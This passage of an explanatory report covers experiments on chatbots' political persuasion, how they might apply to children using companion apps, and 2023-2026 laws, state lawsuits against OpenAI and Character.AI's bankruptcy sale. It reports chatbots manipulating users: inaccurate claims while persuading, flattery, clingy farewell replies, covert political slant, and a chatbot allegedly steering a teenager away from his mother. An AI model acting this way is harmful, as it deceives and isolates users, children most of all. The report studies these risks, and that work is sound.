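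The table gives the average shifts on scales from 0 to 100. The election figures come from Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), and the Massachusetts figure comes from Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

| Experiment | Whom the chatbot tried to persuade | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Likely Trump voters, towards Harris | 3.9 points |
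| United States, 2024 | Likely Harris voters, towards Trump | 1.5 points |
| Canada, 2025 (1,530 people) | Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 (2,118 people) | Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | About 10 points |
| Massachusetts | Voters deciding on psychedelics | About 10 to 14 points |

The American effects look small, but the larger was about four times that of traditional adverts researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, roughly one person in ten changed whom they said they would vote for, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The American effects may have been smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump.

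Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later, so the conversations did more than produce polite answers at the end of a survey.

At the same time, *Science* published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a still larger set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The typical version of the chatbot shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

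A 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o moved people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about three points more. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

#### Facts, true and false

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots different tactics, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. Chatbots told to use facts were the most persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to moral values worked less well than this basic instruction. Across the tactics, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

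The chatbots also made more errors when they made more claims. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. Lying did not explain the chatbots' persuasiveness, however, because telling a model to make up information in a separate test did not make it significantly more convincing.

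In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Instructing the models to use information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, presumably because a long list of facts can become tedious, but it made some other models slightly more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video. The chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. None of the models refused to argue the side it was given.

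#### The same method that keeps people chatting

Hackenburg and colleagues used a technique that closely resembles how Chai tuned its companions. They had a model write at least 12 replies and send the one that a reward model predicted would change the person's mind most, whereas Chai's reward model had scored replies on how engaging they were. Their technique added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models, which had started at 7.3, and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

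A companion company could therefore adapt a system it already uses to keep people talking, but it would need different data. The researchers trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had asked people for their opinions, whereas a companion app usually records messages and return visits. An app would attract attention if it started asking teenagers to rate political statements before and after a chat.

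### Why knowing the user added so little

The British experiments give a reason to doubt the common fear that a companion chatbot like Juno could persuade a child like Mia because it knows her so well. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and political allegiance.

Chatbots without personal information about users shifted opinions by 8.5 points, and having that information added 0.43 points. About 95% of a personalised chatbot's effect therefore came from things it could have said to anyone, which suggests that knowing the user was not the main source of its persuasive power.

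This is probably because most people respond similarly to the same argument. Tailoring helps only if the same fact, such as one about hospital waiting times, convinces one person and puts off another. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had found one.

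*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in 2025, argues that tailoring has worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars accept its power. But the British experiments were large enough to measure even a small effect precisely, so they deserve more weight on whether tailoring improves a political argument in a single conversation. Their estimated gain of half a point could still matter in a close election.

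But the personalisation methods used only a starting score, a short explanation and a few demographic details. Mia's two months of conversation with Juno have revealed far more, including which classmates ignore her, what she is afraid of and when she tends to be upset. None of the methods came close to what Juno could do with this, such as waiting for a night when a political message would comfort her and suggesting that people who hold a certain view would never treat her as her classmates did.

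### What single conversations leave out

A chatbot can also know about someone without having their trust, and the personalisation results provide little evidence about the effect of trust. The chatbots in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, people knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Someone who has grown fond of a companion over several weeks may be less guarded.

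Waldron, however, describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. The researchers concluded that the arguments mattered more than any special authority people gave to AI. If this applies to companions, children's affection for them might add less influence than parents fear. But people may respond differently to a friend than to an expert, and children may rely less on the quality of an argument than adults do.

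A companion can also repeat itself. Suppose that Juno argued for the same view once a month, that each conversation moved Mia by 9 points, and that 40% of any change survived until the next one. Just after each conversation, the total effect would approach

9 + (9 × 0.4) + (9 × 0.4²) + … = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

and it would fall back to 6 points before the next conversation. The sum assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. In reality, Juno would run out of new facts and Mia might get bored, so the true total could be well below 15. If months of familiarity made each conversation more effective, it could be higher.

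As with a product, repetition could also backfire if Juno turned every conversation to politics and Mia noticed an agenda. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment published in 2026, ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

An unannounced slant may be harder to resist. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They then discussed their choices with a chatbot and could change them. After a few exchanges with a biased model, people were more likely to lean the same way it did, whichever party they had favoured at first. This is closer to how a companion might influence someone, because people came for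 help with a task rather than a political argument.

The biggest difference may be that companions already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that outside a paid survey, few people may choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. A campaign would struggle to get a 15-year-old to talk to its chatbot, but the company behind a popular companion would only have to make it bring up politics in conversations teenagers are already having with it.

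### What is known about children

Testers have shown that toys can expose children to a government's position, and the Talking Tom records are strong evidence that one company deliberately controlled its toy's political answers. Changes in opinion after such conversations have not been demonstrated in children. All of the persuasion experiments above studied adults, and the changes they found came mostly after conversations with chatbots that argued at length.

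Even basic research on AI toys is scarce. Spichak reports that researchers at the University of Cambridge found only seven studies of how such toys affect early development, all published before large language models became common. They then observed 14 children playing with an AI toy called Gabbo. It was bad at pretend play, and when a five-year-old told it "I love you", it responded with a reminder to follow the guidelines. A toy that converses this poorly may not persuade many children.

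Children could be easier to persuade than adults because they know less about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found voters easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about. Most ten-year-olds have probably never heard another account of Taiwan's status to weigh against Miiloo's. In the 2018 robot experiments, children sometimes gave wrong answers after robots did, even when the right answer was in front of them.

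On the other hand, young children may not understand or care about such a statement, and would then soon forget it. In the adult experiments, chatbots persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and a five-year-old could hardly follow 20 claims about immigration policy. Miiloo's answer about Taiwan contains one claim and no argument. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to explain the news is much more like the adults in these experiments, so the findings probably apply better to her than to a child with a talking toy.

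Chatbots' influence on teenagers would not always be harmful. Chatbots can correct false beliefs, and a patient explanation of both sides of an issue might be better than what a teenager finds in her social media feed. But whoever controls a chatbot's instructions could make it favor one side.

### How researchers could test it

A study of teenagers would have to measure how their opinions change without leaving them with views the researcher chose. It could use local questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a town should spend money on a skate park or on longer library hours. Half the teenagers would hear the case for one option and half the case for the other, so the study would not push the whole group in one direction. Lin and colleagues took the same precaution with voters.

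Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion, so that the experiment doesn't create an attachment. With a parent's consent and the teenager's agreement, they would randomly assign some to hear the argument from their usual character and others to hear it from an unfamiliar one. Any difference between the groups would come from the relationship, because the facts and wording would be identical. The researchers would exclude anyone in distress and avoid topics related to anything a teenager had confided.

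Everyone would know in advance that a character might argue for one side, although this would probably reduce the effect. The researchers would ask the teenagers for their opinions before the conversation, right after it and a month later. They could also let the teenagers divide a small real donation between the two projects, since people sometimes change a survey answer without changing what they do. At the end, the researchers would explain the study and give everyone the arguments for the other side.

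Such a study would need more people than most research on children and chatbots has had. A standard rule for the number in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ d)²

where σ is how widely opinions vary and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If opinions vary by 25 points and the researchers want to detect a 3-point advantage for the familiar character, they need about 1,100 teenagers in each group. Taking account of each person's starting opinion could cut this to roughly 400, if opinions before and after the conversation are closely related. A companion company could find that many users in an afternoon, but outside researchers would have to recruit them family by family.

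## Laws, lawsuits and company restrictions, 2023 to December 2026

Lawmakers are regulating companion chatbots without a trial that measures their effects on teenagers. In its August 2026 report, JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommended legislation anyway, because it considered the worst cases too serious to ignore and found that voluntary promises from social media companies had mostly failed. In the first seven months of 2026, more than 30 US states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states passed one. A White House order discourages states from regulating AI but exempts child safety, which is partly why several states concentrated on children.

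### Early measures, 2023 to 2025

Italy's data protection authority acted before any American state. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, which makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because Replika's age checks were still inadequate. The authority relied on privacy law, so it did not have to prove that Replika had influenced anyone.

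In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children, made money from engagement and used personal information from chats. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing a company of breaking the law. It can use them to get evidence that outside testers cannot, such as the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots and the signals they train them on.

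California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, a month later. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the law that followed it. Companies must also tell minors that the chatbot is AI, block sexually explicit material for them and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue, according to the bill tracker LegiList. New York's 2025 budget included a similar law. Its main requirements, according to the New York State Senate, are a crisis procedure and a notice that the chatbot is not human, shown at least once a day and in any chat that lasts more than three hours.

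That autumn, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, he supported the bill's aim but argued that its restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban minors from using these products.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month, starting with a two-hour daily limit that it would gradually reduce. Teenagers could still use characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The ban went further than SB 243 required, but the company was facing lawsuits from several families, so the decision is weak evidence of what its own data showed.

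### What California's new law stops a chatbot from writing

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a much more detailed law called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the law even though Adam's parents are suing the company, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

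The enacted text, which CalMatters publishes on its bill tracker, requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from writing certain messages to a child. Many of these messages resemble tactics that testers, researchers and families have described.

| What the company must try to prevent | A similar case |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | The toy Miko 3 telling a tester how much it liked her |
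| Discouraging breaks or suggesting the child must return often | Farewell replies such as "You're leaving already?" |
| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | A character that pleads for virtual flowers |
| Claiming to understand the child through a special relationship | A chatbot allegedly telling Adam that his brother saw only one side of him |
| Discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern | A chatbot allegedly steering Adam away from his mother |
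| Excessive praise or flattery | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew |
| Helping the child hide use or get round parental controls | A character explaining how to sneak a phone into school |

The law also covers romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It therefore directly regulates how a chatbot relates to a child, which SB 243 hardly did.

Some tactics would be hard to classify. A company could argue that answering a farewell with "one more thing" does not discourage a break, because it does not ask anyone to stay. The law also requires only "reasonable measures," so a company that tested its chatbot carefully might comply even if the chatbot occasionally gave a clingy reply.

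The law also requires default settings for children that turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has adequate safeguards.

Under the text, a company can respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by either notifying a parent with a linked account or giving the child quick access to a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves, it must tell a parent where practicable. Lecher describes a stricter rule, writing that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

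#### Enforcement and dates

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply specifically to minors, but sets no later date for that deletion. California laws normally take effect in January, so for about six months companies apparently won't have to remind minors to take breaks.

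Independent audits start later still, by January 2029, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers nearly every dedicated companion app, since even Character.AI's expected revenue was only about a tenth of that. OpenAI and Meta would face audits years before those apps' makers. Legislators also dropped a requirement in earlier versions that the state's Attorney General publish an annual report on the audits. The public will see only a high-level summary posted by each company.

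In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119, a companion chatbot bill, a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of California's law does. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a chatbot may not, among other things, imply that it has a relationship with the child or is an authority figure, flatter the child, or present replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals.

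New York Governor Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies must verify users' ages, offer at least one method that does not need government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Courts could also order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

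California's law combines its list with risk assessments, parental controls and audits, while New York's relies more on its prohibitions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. It is unclear, for example, when a friendly reply becomes flattery. If a child shows a chatbot a poem and the chatbot answers "I love the last line", the reply might count as an opinion, an emotional appeal, or neither.

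### Rules outside the United States

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would bar companies from designing their services to create dependence or replace human contact. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services, and an easy way to leave that the chatbot must not obstruct. The last requirement targets the manipulative replies some chatbots give when users say goodbye. The draft also applied China's usual limits on political content, so a compliant chatbot could still give children the government's position on Taiwan.

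Australia's rules are mainly about content and age. Since March 2026, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner have required companion chatbot companies to keep children away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. The codes do little to restrict a chatbot that is affectionate but never explicit.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Most sponsored recommendations probably wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned. From August 2026, the Act also requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling, but a private companion app may not count as a platform.

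### Which rules reach influence

Most of these measures have more than one aim. The table sorts their main provisions by what they target.

| Target | Examples | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | SB 243, Australia's codes | Stops some dangerous messages, but leaves ordinary persuasion alone |
| Access by age | New York's age checks, Character.AI's ban | Ends the chatbot's influence on children the company identifies |
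| Disclosure that it is AI | SB 243, New York's 2025 law, EU AI Act | Tells children what they are talking to, but not what it wants them to do |
| Emotional dependence | Adam's Law, New York's 2026 law, China's draft | Restricts wording and settings that may build attachment |
| Advertising | Adam's Law, EU Digital Services Act | Restricts targeting and requires labels |
| Use of chat data | Adam's Law, Italy's action | Limits what a company can do with a child's confidences |

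Adam's Law deals most directly with commercial influence. A company may not use what a child said in a chat to target adverts at her, except that during the same session it can show her a labelled advert related to a product interest she has expressed. If Mia asks about cleansers, the app could show a cleanser advert beside that conversation, but it could not add her interest to an advertising profile or use it to choose adverts in her social media feed next week. The law would probably force Snap to change how it uses My AI conversations with Californian teenagers.

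The law is less clear about sponsored steering. It restricts advertising inside chats, but not recommendations a user explicitly requests. If Mia asked Juno to recommend a cleanser, a paid recommendation might be exempt, though it should still need an advertising label. In experiments on adults, such labels had only weak effects.

These rules mostly do not cover political influence. New York's ban on personal opinions might stop Juno from telling Mia which party it likes, but Juno could still try to persuade her with a one-sided list of facts without stating a personal opinion. California's list of prohibited replies does not mention politics.

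Adam's Law also does not ban engagement optimisation. A company can still train a reward model on whether children return the next day, as long as it takes reasonable steps to prevent the prohibited replies. If the chatbot then switched to a tactic that is not on the list, as one did in the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, regulators would have to keep expanding the list.

### Reminders and age checks

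A reminder after three hours would miss most conversations, because the average user spends far less than three hours a day even on a heavily used app such as Talkie. New York's daily notice would reach more children, but many of the young people who wrote on Reddit about feeling guilty towards a companion already knew it was software, so telling them again seems unlikely to change much.

Disclosures may work better as part of the chatbot's replies, as in Kim and colleagues' transcript, where the chatbot mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among adults, telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them worked better than only telling them it was AI, so laws could require companies to tell children what a chatbot is meant to get them to do.

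Every protection for children depends on age checks. California relies mainly on an age range that a phone's operating system or app store passes to the app. The child doesn't have to upload a passport to each chatbot company, but the check may fail if she entered a false birthday when she set up the phone.

Some companies instead predict age from behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of an app's 1,000 users are children, and that its software flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10 children and ask 45 adults to prove their age, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. Stricter software would catch more children but inconvenience more adults.

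### Limits on warmth, memory and time

The evidence for restricting relational style is stronger than the evidence for reminders. It comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment with children and Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with adults. The steering method used in the trial also suggests that a company could make its chatbot less relationship-seeking without rebuilding it.

But the benefit might be smaller than lawmakers hope. A law that stopped only the most extreme declarations of love could still allow the moderately warm chatbots that adults in the trial generally became most attached to. Mia could also come to rely on a rather dry chatbot if she told it about her lunches every day.

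Turning memory off has weaker support, because memory made little difference in the same trial. The trial was too short to test what a company could do with a year of a child's private conversations, so the rule is easier to justify as protecting the child's privacy than as reducing attachment.

A two-hour limit would mainly affect heavy users, though it is unclear whether heavy use causes their worse outcomes. The limit also counts only time spent on chatbots run by the same company, so a child who reached it could switch to another company's app. The one-hour session limit may be more useful, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

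No known study has tested how any of these limits affect children over time. Researchers could do so by comparing states with different rules and start dates. For example, they could survey teenagers in New York and a similar state before January 2027 and again several months later, then compare the changes.

### What a ban on under-18s would do

A ban would stop a companion chatbot from influencing the children it kept out, but it could push some of them towards apps with weaker safeguards. Some Australian children already use companion apps meant only for adults. Other children might take the same problems to ChatGPT, which is easier to reach and much harder to ban because they need it for schoolwork.

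When Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat, researchers could have followed its teenage users to see whether they slept better, talked more to friends or moved to another app. No such study appears to have been published, and a study started now would have to rely on the users' memories of how they felt a year ago.

Adams's Law may encourage companies to exclude children. Most of its duties apply only to companies that allow child users, while a company that excludes children mostly has to check ages and describe how it does so. For a small app with few teenage customers, exclusion could be the cheapest way to comply. This is close to the outcome Newsom warned about when he vetoed AB 1064.

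### Privacy, speech and isolated teenagers

**Privacy.** Age checks can require users to give a company more personal information, including adults who discuss private matters with a companion. New York's deletion rule and its alternative to government identification reduce this privacy risk. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives all its users most of the protections meant for children. Few companion apps are likely to choose this, since adults would lose romantic characters and could chat for only two hours a day.

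**Free speech.** Character Technologies had argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output, but the settlement with Megan Garcia left that question open. New York's ban on opinions looks especially open to challenge because it restricts even harmless opinions. States can reply that they are regulating the design of a commercial product for children. On those grounds, a ban on begging a child for gifts would be easier to defend than a ban on saying which poem is better. Adam's Law includes a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one provision.

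Vague rules could also restrict children's access to information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this objection to California's separate law on addictive social media, and the same objection applies to chatbot rules. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill, which regulated "advanced chatbots", would have covered homework tutors, language-learning apps and shopping assistants. The later text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* refers to "artificial intelligence companions", which partly answers the complaint. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

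Restrictions on companion chatbots could take support away from some teenagers, such as a gay teenager in a small town who may have nobody else to talk to at midnight. They would probably affect gay teenagers more than straight teenagers, who were less likely to use companions in the Australian survey. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports banning simulated companionship to make AI safer for children. A ban is a reasonable response to dependence, but it does not give these teenagers another person to confide in.

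Adam's Law explicitly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The evidence that companions provide lasting relief is weak, so teenagers may lose less from restrictions than they expect, although a few could lose something important. Alerts to parents can endanger a child if the parents are the problem. Under the law, a company that chooses to send alerts should not notify a parent when doing so risks serious harm to the child, but the company would often have only the child's messages to judge by.

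### States take OpenAI to court

State attorneys general have also used older consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a lawsuit. These eight states used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the suits did not come from eight independent investigations.

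The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that the company used excessive agreement and imitations of emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it but sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends. Several states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data unlawfully.

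OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Even if the second claim is true, it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled parents about how well those protections work.

The states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Their complaints also cover bad medical advice and AI agents that hacked other companies, so children's relationships with chatbots are only one part of the dispute. A state could win by proving that OpenAI made false claims about safety, without showing that ChatGPT changed what any particular child believed. The internal documents that OpenAI has to hand over may therefore be better evidence about influence than the verdicts.

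Oregon followed on 17 November, when its Justice Department announced a $2.035 billion action accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (OPB, 2026) reports that the state also wants stronger safeguards. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

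### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, planning to sell or license nearly everything it owned. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. In a blog post, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies invited other buyers to bid for the rest.

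The rest included the app and its users' conversations. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says characters had posed as therapists and doctors, and the company had collected sensitive information through these chats. A child who thought she was talking to a therapist may have shared things she would never post on social media.

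A Justice Department official then asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

The states had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the company's 48-page template for a sale contract included none of them. The court could still add protections when it approved a sale.

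In mid-November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm that was one day old. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent, and that its privacy promises would end once the sale closed. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge made it identify them, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

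Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. Character.ai valued the winning bid at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that under-18s' accounts and associated data would not transfer.

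This is an important concession, but it depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18. If 1% of the other 18.9 million accounts belong to children who gave a false age, the buyer would receive 189,000 children's accounts. The account of someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2024 could also transfer, with everything she wrote as a child, because she is now about 18. California's ban on selling children's chatbot data will not help her, because it begins in July 2027.

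As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. The buyer would also get Character.AI's models. If the company trained them on teenagers' conversations, leaving the teenagers' accounts out of the sale would not remove what the models had learned from those conversations.
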